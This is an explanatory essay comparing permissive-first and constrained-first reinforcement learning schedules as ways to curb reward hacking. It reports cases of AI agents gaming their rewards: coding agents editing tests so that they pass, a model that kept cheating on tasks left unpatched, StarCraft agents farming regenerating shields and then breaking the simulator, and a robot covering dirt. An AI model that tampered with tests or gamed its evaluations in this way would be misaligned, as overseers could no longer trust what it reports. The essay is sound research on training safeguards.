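# Should reinforcement learning start permissive and tighten, or start constrained and relax?

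## What it means to permit or forbid actions during training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores how it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Developers can train an agent this way without specifying how to do the task, but the agent can also learn ways of scoring well that they didn't intend. They therefore usually restrict what it may do or what earns reward. They can allow a lot at first and add restrictions once the agent misbehaves, or they can start with tight restrictions and relax them as it learns. The central question is which order leaves the finished agent less likely to use a loophole when one is open.

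A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files and run commands. In one kind of training task, the agent gets a bug report and a copy of the code, and it earns 1 if the project's tests pass when it finishes and 0 if they fail. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build such tasks in bulk. They collect past bugs and their fixes from public projects, roll the code back to before the fix, and keep tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct fix. If the agent can write to the folder that holds the tests, it can earn 1 either by repairing the bug or by editing the tests until they pass.

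Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, built 32 training tasks in which an agent can rewrite the expected answers or mark a test as one that should fail. Another 224 tasks had related weaknesses.

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each situation, and training changes it. An exploit is an action or strategy that earns reward without doing the intended task, and reward hacking means earning high reward through exploits. The proxy reward is the imperfect score used in training, such as whether the tests in the folder pass. The gold reward is the score that measures the intended task, such as whether the program now works. Developers rarely have a gold reward, or they would train on it. Researchers who study reward hacking build one and keep it out of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible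 Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for instance, rewards coding models through a leaky evaluator and uses a strict one only for auditing.

If nothing is done to stop it, the exploit can take over suddenly. In the unrestricted run by Lu and colleagues, hacking stayed rare for about 50 training steps and then surged. They put its onset at step 72, the first step at which the ten-step average hacking rate reached 20% and then stayed at 10% or more for the next 20 steps. By the last ten of 160 steps, about 66% of attempts were hacks. However, their model had a head start because it had trained on 3,000 examples of hacking and 8,000 honest ones before reinforcement learning.

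### Ways to restrict the agent

The most direct way to forbid an action is to remove it from the policy's options. An action mask does this by setting the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the policy chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. Masking one raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33, and the masked action's own score receives no update. The paper's experiments used a strategy game, where a program can work out which units are valid choices. A coding agent writes free-form commands, and many different commands can change a file, so its mask would probably have to be cruder, such as an editing tool that cannot access the test folder.

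A shield works similarly but takes more account of what an action could lead to. It uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions as the agent runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning and illustrated it with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once opened, the inflow valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in up to two litres a second. Opening it at 95 litres doesn't immediately break the rule, but the tank could overflow before the valve can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

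Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice. Before the choice, it gives the agent a list of safe actions, which has the same effect as a mask. After the choice, it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. When it replaces an action, the designer must decide what reward to assign to the agent's original choice, since the environment's reward came from the substitute. The designer can penalize the original choice, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out, or give it the substitute's reward, which leaves the agent no reason to avoid it. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

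*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists two further options. The agent can learn only from the substitute action, or it can learn from the substitute and also be penalized for the original. In the paper's pendulum and quadrotor tasks, penalizing the agent whenever the safety check intervened improved training. So knowing that an agent was shielded isn't enough to know what it learned about the blocked action.

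A penalty leaves an action available but reduces the reward for taking it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it, and the proxy reward came from a sensor that counted cells that didn't look dirty. Without a penalty, the trained robot reached a sensor score of 23 and delivered no dirt to the bin. With a penalty of 2 for each use of the rug, and for dirt still in hand at the end, it again reached 23, but delivered two of the four patches and covered none. The penalty was probably not the only reason for the improvement, because Osei also trained the second robot for longer (800 episodes against 500) and included demonstrations of honest cleaning that made up half of each training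 batch. An exploit that the detector misses also keeps its full reward.

Instead of fixing the price of a bad action, a designer can fix how much of it to tolerate. This is the idea of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out as a standard framework for cases where it is easier to state a reward and some limits separately than to fold everything into the reward. Write π for a policy, J(π) for the total reward it collects on average, and J_C(π) for the total cost it incurs on average, with later amounts counting for somewhat less in both totals. The cost limit is d. The problem is then:

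maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

For the coding agent, an attempt might have a cost of 1 if it edits the tests and 0 otherwise. If later costs are not discounted, setting d = 0.05 allows the agent to edit the tests in one attempt out of twenty.

The Lagrangian method, the usual way to solve a CMDP, turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size. As Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) explain in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trains on reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier λ tends to rise while average cost exceeds the limit d and to fall while it is below. Algorithms built for unconstrained problems can therefore do the training, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) also points out.

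Suppose an honest attempt fixes the bug one time in five, and editing the tests always works. Honest work earns 0.2 on average and the exploit earns 1 − λ, so the exploit stops being worthwhile once λ passes 0.8. But under a limit of d = 0.05, the best policy edits the tests in exactly 5% of attempts and earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, against 0.20 for never editing them. Whenever the exploit earns more reward than honest work and the cost limit is above zero, the optimal policy exploits as much as the limit allows.

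Patching means changing the environment or its scoring so that a known exploit no longer earns reward. For example, the developer might restore the original tests before scoring. The agent can still edit the tests, and early in training it will, but the edits earn nothing. The agent still gets a training signal without an explicit penalty, as Lu and colleagues show. Their algorithm makes 16 attempts at each task, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts fix the bug, four edit the tests and eight fail. Before the patch, eight attempts earn 1, the average is 0.5, and each edit gets a relative score of +1. After the patch, only the four real fixes earn 1, the average drops to 0.25, and each edit gets a relative score of about −0.58, so training discourages editing the tests.

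Training discourages a patched exploit only if at least one attempt in the group solves the task. If all 16 attempts earn zero, every relative score is zero, and the exploit becomes neither more nor less likely. A patch therefore has the least effect on hard tasks, where honest success is rare, at least until the agent improves.

Figures in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) provide some evidence that tampering is no longer associated with success once developers harden an environment. Attempts that tampered with the tests succeeded about 47% of the time, and attempts that tampered with the evaluation machinery about 41%, compared with roughly 60% overall. This is only a correlation, and Gui found that attempts to cheat cluster on the hardest problems, which would lower their success rate anyway.

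The restrictions compare as follows.

| Restriction | In the coding example | Does the agent get to try the action? | Learning signal about the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, or shield before the choice | The editing tool does not reach the test folder | No | Normally none |
| Shield after the choice | A filter swaps an edit to the tests for a harmless command | It can choose the action, but the action never runs | Up to the designer: a punishment, the substitute's reward, or none |
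| Penalty | A detector spots the edit and subtracts from the reward | Yes | Negative, if the detector catches it |
| Expected cost limit | Edits may occur in at most 5% of attempts on average | Yes | A penalty that grows while the average is over the limit and shrinks while it is under |
| Patching | The original tests return before scoring | Yes | No reward, which counts against the action when other attempts succeed |

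### The two orders as schedules

A curriculum is a planned sequence of training conditions, and each of the two orders is a curriculum over restrictions. If training has stages 1 to T, permissive-first training lowers the cost limit over time, d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … ≥ d_T, or limits each stage to a subset of the previous stage's allowed actions. Constrained-first training raises the limit or expands the action set. A developer who leaves the tests writable, notices the cheating at step 80 and patches it has run a permissive-first schedule, even if unintentionally. One who locks the tests before step 1 and never unlocks them has followed neither order, because the restriction stays constant, which makes the run a useful baseline for both.

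The schedules also end with different restrictions. Permissive-first training finishes with the tests locked, while constrained-first training may finish with them writable, so the number of exploits in the last stage would mostly reflect whether the policy could edit the tests. A fair comparison runs both finished policies in the same environment, with the same loophole open.

### What each order should achieve

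Such a comparison measures latent exploit tendency, which is a policy's readiness to use an exploit. This readiness does not show while the exploit is blocked or unrewarded. Researchers can measure it by giving the finished policy tasks in which the loophole is open and counting how often the policy takes it. They can also run a re-exposure test, in which they reopen a closed loophole, resume training, and count the steps until exploitation returns. The two methods can give different results, since a policy might leave an open loophole alone at first and still relearn the exploit very fast.

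People often compare training schedules on other goals, which a schedule can meet without changing the model's latent tendency to hack. The goal most easily confused with reducing that tendency is a low exploit rate while restrictions are in force. Lu and colleagues began patching the training tasks of a model that was already cheating heavily. Within two steps, the share of attempts on those tasks in which it hacked dropped from 88.3% to 0.0%. After 80 steps of this training, the model still hacked in about 86% of attempts on 120 separate, unpatched tasks.

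Final return, the amount of reward the finished policy collects, is another goal. It means little unless it is measured in gold reward, as the example of the two cleaning robots with identical sensor scores shows.

Violations during training matter a great deal when the forbidden action is itself harmful. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or injure people nearby. Violations matter much less for a coding agent in an isolated sandbox, where editing test files harms nobody. A developer could reasonably accept a thousand such edits in exchange for a policy that leaves tests alone afterwards. Research on safe reinforcement learning developed largely around problems like the robot arm's. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during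 training or only once training has converged. Neither guarantee covers what the policy does after someone lifts the constraint. If a permitted action replaces each vetoed one and the agent receives the replacement's reward, the agent could choose the forbidden action every time and still have a perfect safety record.

For the same reason, results about cost limits, action sets and scoring loopholes do not automatically carry over to one another. A cost limit needs a cost function, and an action mask needs a list of forbidden actions, so in both cases someone has already identified the bad behaviour. But nobody may have noticed a scoring loophole, and the exploit may consist entirely of permitted actions. In one task that Lu and colleagues used, the policy had to write a number-theoretic formula, which was tested on only two inputs, 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy learned to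 return 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. No sensible mask would have prevented this, because the task required writing formulas.

The formulation matters even among cost limits. Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations, some of which bound the average cost while others must hold with certainty. Osei's gridworld shows the difference, because its proxy total always equals the true total plus the cost. If training caps the cost at K in every episode, the true total can never fall more than K below the proxy total. A limit on the average cost guarantees this only on average, so a policy that behaves well in nineteen episodes and games the proxy in the twentieth can still satisfy it. The equation holds only because the cost counts every way of gaming the proxy in that small environment.

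Closing one scoring loophole can also leave another open. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents playing the video game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units had shields that regenerated, so instead of winning, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and struck them again. After a patch blocked that trick, the agents broke the game simulator. Tightening a cost limit on a known behaviour has no obvious equivalent to this switch to a new exploit, so an experiment that schedules cost limits for a simulated robot is weak evidence about test tampering until someone finds the same effect in coding agents.

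## The case for starting permissive and tightening

Most of the evidence for permissive-first training comes from experiments that schedule cost limits for simulated robots, and some comes from training language models to reason in fewer words. None of these experiments involves a known scoring loophole, but the argument behind them is general.

An agent improves only when some of its attempts earn more reward than others. Early in training most attempts are poor, and those that make progress on the task often break a rule. If none of those attempts earns any reward under strict limits, the agent has almost nothing to learn from, and the easiest way to obey the rules may be to do nothing. In a simulator nobody gets hurt when the agent breaks a rule, so developers can let it learn the task first and tighten the limits once it is competent. They also get a record of what the agent does when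 nothing stops it, which should be a better guide to what to forbid than a list written in advance.

### Lowering a cost limit during training

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) turns this idea into a formal problem. Its example is a rescue team that can spend at most three minutes in freezing water but can practise for up to fifteen in warmer water. The problem has two constrained Markov decision processes, one for training and one for deployment, which differ only in their cost limits. The training limit, d_train, is at least as high as the deployment limit, d_deploy. The agent trains for a fixed number of episodes under d_train, and the goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying d_deploy. In a simulator, d_train can be infinite, which removes the constraint from training.

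Shperberg and colleagues do not keep the loose limit until the end. They lower it gradually, in what they call a Cost-Limit Curriculum. Three of their schedules depend only on p, the fraction of training completed:

- Linear: d(p) = (1 − p) × d_train + p × d_deploy
- Cosine: d(p) = c × d_train + (1 − c) × d_deploy, where c = cos(90° × p)
- Exponential: d(p) = d_deploy + (d_train − d_deploy) × (e^(−p) − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−1))

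All three schedules start at d_train and finish at d_deploy. For the rescue workers, with limits of 15 and 3 minutes, the halfway limit would be 9 minutes on the linear schedule, about 11.5 on the cosine and about 7.5 on the exponential. The cosine schedule stays permissive the longest.

A fixed schedule also lets developers estimate the total harm in advance, which matters if they train a real machine. Some algorithms bound how far each update can overshoot the current limit. With these algorithms, the total harm during training is at most the sum of the limits plus the sum of those bounds. On the linear schedule, the limits average (d_train + d_deploy) / 2 per episode, so developers can calculate a starting limit from the total harm they will accept.

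### The two RiverGrid maps

RiverGrid is a small grid world based on the rescue example. The agent has to reach a goal tile, and each time step on a river tile adds 1 to its cost. Using two algorithms, Shperberg and colleagues compared the three schedules with training at the final limit throughout. PPO-Lagrangian adds the Lagrangian method's adjustable penalty to PPO, a standard training algorithm. CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced, is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update.

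On the first map, the agent has to cross at least five river tiles to reach the goal, and the limit is five, so it must walk straight across. Under the strict limit, both algorithms ended with an agent that stood still at its starting position. An untrained agent that enters the river will probably wander and exceed the limit, while standing still uses none of it. With any of the three schedules, both algorithms learned to cross the river.

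On the second map the limit is one river tile, and a dry route leads around the water. With strict training, both algorithms found the dry route. Under each of the three schedules, every run of both algorithms ended in a policy that broke the final limit. The agent probably settled on a route through the river while the limit was loose. Both algorithms change the policy only slightly at each update, and small changes to a route through the river don't turn it into the dry route.

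The result on this second map weakens the case for starting permissive. The agent learned a behaviour under loose limits and kept it after the limits tightened, even though strict training had found a policy that obeyed the tighter limits.

Shperberg and colleagues respond with a schedule that adapts to the agent. A supervising program, which they call the teacher, sets the limit as follows:

1. It starts the agent at d_train and records average reward and average cost over two consecutive windows of episodes.
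2. If either average has changed by more than a set tolerance (10% in the experiments), the agent is still learning, and the teacher leaves the limit alone.
3. If both averages are steady and the cost is within the current limit, the teacher lowers the limit. It takes C, the average cost in the latest window, and subtracts (C − d_deploy) divided by the number of episodes left. The limit never goes below d_deploy.
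4. If both averages are steady but the cost is above the current limit, the agent is stuck. The teacher keeps the limit and adds random noise to the policy, so that the agent tries other things.
5. After lowering the limit or adding noise, it waits for at least one more window before it checks again.

Suppose the current limit is 15, the final limit is 3, and the agent settles at a cost of 10 with 700 episodes left. The new limit is 10 − 7/700 = 9.99. Nearly all of the drop from 15 comes from removing allowance the agent wasn't using. The subtracted term becomes large only when few episodes remain.

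With the dynamic teacher, both algorithms found the dry route on the second map, so permissive-first training doesn't have to end in the bad policy, at least in a toy problem. But the noise in step 4 starts only when the measured cost exceeds the limit. If the agent had settled on an exploit that the cost function didn't count, it would have appeared stable and compliant, and the teacher would have kept tightening.

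### Results on simulated robots

The larger test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to push a box to a target area, drive to a goal or press the correct button among many hazards. Each step with an unsafe outcome counted as 1 toward the safety limit. Every run lasted 10 million steps, with relaxed limits for the first 95% and the deployment limit for the last 5%. Shperberg and colleagues ran each combination of task, algorithm and schedule with five random seeds.

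Every schedule earned more reward than strict training on all three tasks. The ranges below show the smallest and largest gains across the tasks.

| Schedule | Gain in return over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain in return over CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% to 300% | 3% to 30% |
| Linear | 20% to 600% | 5% to 60% |
| Cosine | 20% to 400% | 10% to 40% |
| Dynamic teacher | 40% to 900% | 15% to 80% |

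The largest percentage gains, such as 900%, may mainly reflect how little strict training earned on those tasks. CPO often broke the final limit, to a similar extent whether it trained under that limit throughout or with the curriculum. The comparison between schedules is still fair, but many of the CPO policies do not solve the stated problem. The cause is probably the algorithm rather than the schedule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, also reports that Lagrangian methods kept to cost limits more consistently than CPO in Safety Gym. The PPO-Lagrangian policies satisfied the limit with and without the curriculum, so their results are better evidence that a loose start finds better policies.

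Changing the algorithm can have much the same effect as changing the limit. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds to CPO a safety budget that loosens the constraint early in training and shrinks towards zero. In a simulated drone task, costs began near those of an unconstrained agent and gradually fell to the limit. The full method earned considerably more reward than plain CPO, at slightly higher cost.

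### When an early penalty creates the exploit

The agent that stood still in RiverGrid was useless, but it wasn't hacking, since standing still earned it nothing. A restriction that adds a bonus for good conduct to the reward does create an exploit, because an idle agent can collect the bonus. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) gives the example of a robot that minimises its energy use by never moving.

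Their remedy is a two-stage reward:

reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

The behaviour reward covers things like saving energy and moving smoothly. In the first stage its weight, w, is zero, so the agent learns only from the task reward. Once the task reward stops improving, the program raises w towards its final value. The comparison agents trained with the final value of w from the beginning. On four robot-arm tasks with a final w of 0.25, the two-stage agents succeeded 97.6% of the time, against 62.1% for the comparison agents. On a mobile-robot task, the rates were 65.8% and 52.4%.

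This is the evidence for permissive-first training that comes closest to reward hacking. It suggests that strict reward terms can push an agent early in training into an exploit that a more competent agent would ignore. But the loophole was in the behaviour reward, and the task reward was sound. If the loophole is in the task reward, as with a coding agent that can edit its own tests, a first stage that uses only the task reward will fully reward the exploit.

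### Tightening at the agent's own pace

A schedule fixed in advance can tighten faster than the agent learns. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) avoids this by setting the budget from the agent's recent results. Its constraint is also stricter than a limit on average cost, because an attempt earns reward only if its own total cost stays within the budget. The paper applies this method to language models that solve maths problems, where the cost is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), so a correct answer earns nothing if it is even one token over the budget.

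Write α* for the final budget, and V(α) for the average reward that the current policy would earn under a budget of α. The rule is:

choose the α closest to α* for which V(α) ≥ β

The threshold β was 0.5 in the main experiments, so that about half of the attempts kept earning reward. A larger budget never disqualifies an attempt that a smaller one accepts, so V(α) never falls as α increases, and a binary search can find the right budget. The search tries the midpoint of the range, moves to the lower half if V(α) reaches β there and to the upper half if it doesn't, and repeats. It needs no new attempts, because the program can score stored ones against any budget. If the policy can't reach β even without a limit, the rule lowers the threshold to the highest value the policy can reach.

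Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right seven times, using 40, 55, 60, 70, 90, 120 and 150 tokens. Under the final budget of 14 tokens, every attempt would earn zero. A budget of 90 rewards five of the ten attempts and a budget of 89 rewards only four, so the rule sets the budget at 90. As the model learns to answer more briefly, the rule lowers the budget.

Tzannetos and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce training in one simple case. An agent makes H left-or-right choices in a row and arrives at one of 2^H endpoints. The cost of the endpoints rises from left to right, and only the leftmost fits the final budget. A random policy reaches it with probability 1/2^H, so an agent trained under the final budget from the start needs about 2^H attempts before it sees any reward. Under the adaptive rule, the first budget allows the left half of the endpoints, and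 the agent quickly learns to go left at the first fork. The next budget allows only the leftmost quarter, so the agent learns to go left at the second fork, and so on. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to H³. For H = 30, ignoring constant factors, this is 27,000 attempts instead of about a billion.

The proof depends on how the costs are laid out. Each loose budget rewards a choice that is also correct under the strict budget, so the agent never has to unlearn what it learned early. On the second RiverGrid map, the loose limit probably rewarded crossing the river, which was wrong under the strict limit. The two results are compatible because a permissive start helps when the behavior learned under the loose limit is still correct under the strict one, and can do harm when it isn't.

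Tzannetos and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, on two sets of school-level word problems. The final budgets were 10% to 35% of the original answers' length. The table shows the share of test questions that each model answered correctly and within budget at the end of training. The fixed schedule is exponential and reaches the final budget halfway through training. The constant penalty subtracts reward for length and never changes.

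| Model and problem set | Strict budget throughout | Fixed schedule | Constant length penalty | Adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SVAMP | 59% | 55% | 69% | 74% |
| MetaMath, SVAMP | 0% | 48% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| MetaMath, GSM8K | 0% | 10% | 47% | 53% |

In three of the four settings, strict training produced nothing, a clear case of an agent getting too little reward to learn from. In the fourth, Qwen on SVAMP, the strict model scored about 61% and the adaptive model about 74% in a separate test on consumer hardware. The untrained model scored 77%, but it used about 140 tokens per answer, while the adaptive model used about three. The average response time on an Apple M1 laptop chip fell from 7.5 seconds to 0.6.

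The constant penalty finished within five to ten percentage points of the adaptive budget in every setting, even though it never changes the limits. Most of the improvement over strict training therefore seems to come from giving the model partial credit, and gradual tightening adds a smaller amount.

*Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compares strict and loose starts using a reward that did give the strict model partial credit. The reward scored correctness and closeness to a target length separately, so a correct answer that ran too long still earned something. One version of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a fixed target of 87 tokens, while another trained with a target that fell from 256 tokens to 87. On GSM8K, the version with the falling target scored 86.20% and the one with the fixed target scored 82.71%, with answers of almost the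 same length. Among versions trained and tested on MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, the falling target scored 43.40% and the fixed target 38.80%. A loose start still helped, but the gap of three to five points was much smaller than in the experiments where an answer over budget earned nothing.

*Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching* (2026) applies the same reasoning to images. It trains a model to work from fewer pieces of an image but allows more of them at first, on the grounds that starting with an extreme limit produces attempts too poor to learn from.

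### Does an exploit help the agent learn the task?

In most of these experiments, the loose limit allowed behavior that was useful for the task. An agent has to enter the river to learn how to cross it, and a model that can reason at length can find the right method before it learns to be brief. But letting a coding agent edit the tests doesn't help in this way, because editing them doesn't teach it to fix bugs.

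In the earlier example, the coding agent's honest attempts succeed one time in five. If it makes 16 honest attempts at a task with the tests locked, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%, so the agent isn't starved of reward. Unlocking the tests would add reward only for editing them. On a task so hard that no honest attempt succeeds, the agent would learn nothing with the tests locked and only the exploit with them unlocked. The starvation argument is therefore a poor reason to leave a known exploit open.

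The case for starting permissive is stronger when the alternative is a crude restriction. Suppose the only way to stop an agent from changing the tests is to stop it from running them. The agent then loses feedback it needs to find the bug, and strict training could fail much as it did on the first RiverGrid map. A developer might reasonably allow access at first and withdraw it later, though an environment that lets the agent run the tests without changing them would be better than either approach.

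### Using the free phase to find out what to forbid

The second argument for starting permissive is that developers can learn from the agent's early misbehaviour. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) use this misbehaviour directly in training. They wanted a policy with a cost limit of 18, but trained the starting policy with a limit of 28 because the looser limit produced more high-reward attempts and also more unsafe ones. Their method, SIM, then sorts attempts into good and bad sets. An attempt is good if its reward is above a threshold and its cost is within the final limit, and bad if its reward is too low or its cost is too high. Further training makes the policy more like the good set and less like the bad one.

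SIM earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit in all six Safety Gym environments that Hoang and colleagues tried. Versions that used only the good attempts or only the bad ones did worse in the two environments where they were tested. So the unsafe attempts from the loose phase were useful as examples of what to avoid.

Hoang and colleagues tested a variant that is especially relevant to loopholes. They withheld the cost function, started from a policy trained with no constraint, and gave the method only a label for each attempt that broke the rule. In the two environments they tested, it still produced safe policies with competitive reward. Developers using this approach don't need a formula for cheating before training begins, as long as someone can recognise it afterwards. Freitag and colleagues store the two parts of the reward separately, so that after the switch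 the agent can learn from its old attempts, rescored under the new rule. In principle, developers could also rescore old attempts after discovering an exploit, but this works only with algorithms that can learn from old data.

Both methods depend on someone noticing the problem. An unnoticed exploit earns high reward at no recorded cost, so SIM would place it in the good set and train the policy to imitate it. Developers sometimes find loopholes during training, as with the StarCraft II agents that farmed regenerating shields, but the agent is learning the exploit until they do. The free phase is therefore most useful as a source of information if developers can discard the policy that produced it. They could run a permissive trial, list the exploits, fix the environment and then train a fresh policy, which would never practise the exploits they had found.

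### If the limits loosen again

Shperberg and colleagues measured reward and cost under the final limit, and Tzannetos and colleagues measured accuracy under the final budget. Neither they nor the others who tested a loose start raised the limit again to see whether the early behaviour came back. Shperberg and colleagues list as a limitation that they considered only limits that stay level or fall. Tzannetos and colleagues note that their method's effect on the model's internal behaviour is unclear.

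A policy that has lost the early behaviour and one that avoids it only while the penalty is in force would score the same in every experiment above, but the second could be much more likely to exploit loopholes once the penalty is removed. There is some reason to worry that the behaviour survives, since the model that Lu and colleagues trained on patched tasks kept cheating wherever the loophole was still open.

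A re-exposure test would be simple to add. Researchers could run it on one robot policy trained on a falling limit and another trained on the strict limit throughout, and compare how soon their costs rise. If costs rise much sooner for the policy trained on the falling limit, then its early freedom had a lasting effect that the final scores did not show. Higher costs alone would not be a failure, because an agent should use a larger allowance if doing so earns more reward.

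Even that test would compare a falling limit with a constant one. The Safety Gym and language-model gains were also measured mainly against training with strict or full terms throughout. These results are evidence that a loose start can earn more reward than limits that stay strict, but none of the comparisons included an agent whose limits started strict and loosened as it improved.

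## The case for starting constrained and relaxing

The more actions an agent has, the less often it can try each one, and it may never find the right combination. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row. A random policy gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts if it has two actions to choose from, and once in ten billion if it has ten. A restriction that removes mostly useless actions therefore gives the agent more reward to learn from, whereas the strict cost limits that left agents motionless prevented the early attempts they needed.

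A permissive start is also risky outside a simulator. Much of a self-driving car's training has to happen in a real car, where a collision early in training is as bad as a later one.

The most relevant argument about loopholes is that training can't reinforce an exploit that never earns reward. If the tests stay locked until a coding agent is good at fixing bugs, training can't reinforce editing them during that time. Once the tests are unlocked, the agent's skill may also weaken the reinforcement for editing them. Under the scoring that Lu and colleagues used, a successful attempt gets a relative score of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of attempts in its group that succeed. A successful edit to the tests scores +2 when p is 0.2 and +0.33 when p is 0.9, so each edit pushes the policy about a sixth as hard at the higher success rate.

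This protection is weakest on hard tasks, where honest success stays rare. It also doesn't erase anything the policy knew beforehand.

### Learning with training wheels

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on how adults teach a child to ride a bicycle. The adults start with training wheels, then follow the child and stay ready to catch a fall, then let the child ride alone in elbow and knee guards. Each of these safeguards would keep the child safe while in use. But training wheels eventually hold the child back, so the adults, who don't need to know how to ride themselves, move on when they see that the child is ready.

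In the paper, the student is a reinforcement learning agent and the teacher is a program with a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. The trigger states surround the dangerous states, so the teacher always intervenes before the student reaches danger.

The teacher also limits how often the student may need rescuing, because the rescues end when training does. If the teacher tolerates an average of τ rescues and κ₁ failures per attempt, the student could average up to τ + κ₁ failures without the teacher, since every former rescue could become a failure. So if the finished agent may average at most κ failures per attempt, a policy that meets the training limits also meets the final one when τ + κ₁ ≤ κ. For example, a student that needs rescuing in at most one attempt in ten, and never fails otherwise,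 will fail in at most one attempt in ten on its own.

The teacher's curriculum is a sequence of interventions with a rule for switching between them, such as moving on once average reward is above one threshold and the violation rate is below another. The teacher learns this curriculum by trial and error across many students. It trains a student, checks the final policy, adjusts the curriculum and starts again with a new student.

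The first test was Frozen Lake, a ten-by-ten grid in which the student must reach a goal without falling into a lake. The ice is slippery, so the student moves in its chosen direction only 80% of the time. A soft reset moves a student that gets too close to a lake back one step, and a hard reset sends it back to the start. The teacher tuned its curriculum on 30 students, and the researchers then measured how well new students did without help.

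| Training condition | Success rate without the teacher | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft resets one tile from a lake | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft resets two tiles from a lake | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard resets only | 0.0% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | about 3,076 |

Students that trained only with hard resets didn't explore enough to find the goal. Soft resets let students find the goal, but also let them recover from mistakes in a way the real environment doesn't, so their performance levelled off. The tuned curriculum started with soft resets and switched to hard ones.

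This result strongly supports protecting the student during training, but it's weaker evidence for relaxing constraints gradually. The switch from soft to hard resets made the consequences of mistakes more severe, the tolerance for rescues fell from 0.1 to zero, and the students got full freedom only when training ended.

The second test, Lunar Lander, fits the constrained-first pattern better. The student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground, without being able to sense its height above the surface. The teacher kept the craft inside a funnel above the pad and widened the funnel later in training. Students trained with this tuned curriculum succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% when the funnel was always narrow, 79.2% when it was always wide, and 88.5% with no teacher. They failed an average of 1.7 times each during training, compared with 1,251 times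 for students without a teacher.

The same curriculum worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network. They finished two or three percentage points behind students without a teacher, but again failed about two or three times instead of more than a thousand. So in Lunar Lander the constrained start prevented almost all the crashes but didn't produce a clearly better policy. If simulated crashes do no harm, that result gives a developer little reason to use a teacher.

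### Growing the action set

*Growing Action Spaces* (Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) restricts the agent's choices to make exploration easier, not for safety. Its main test was StarCraft battles with 50 to 100 units on each side. Each unit has 17 options, because it can stop, or move or attack in any of eight directions. An army of 80 units has 17⁸⁰, or about 10⁹⁸, possible joint actions.

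The agent starts with the whole army as one group, so every unit takes the same action and the agent has only 17 options. The program later splits the army into two groups and then four, which gives 17⁴ = 83,521 options. These action sets are nested (each contains the one before it) because separate groups can always take the same action.

The method relies on off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy from data that another policy generated:

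1. The agent keeps a separate estimate, Q_ℓ(s, a), of how much reward action a will lead to in situation s at each level ℓ of the action sets.
2. At the start of each battle, it picks a level. It always picks the smallest set at first, and a linear schedule gradually moves it to larger ones.
3. It uses the battle to update the estimates for that level and every larger one. A battle that one group fought is also a valid example of four groups acting alike.
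4. It estimates the value of a new action as the value of the closest action in the smaller set, called its parent, plus a learned correction: Q_{ℓ+1}(s, a) = Q_ℓ(s, parent(a)) + Δ_ℓ(s, a).

Suppose the agent has learned that sending the whole army north is worth 0.6. When the army splits, the estimated value of sending one half north also starts at about 0.6, because the correction is initially small. The agent then only has to learn how much better or worse it is to send half than to send the whole army.

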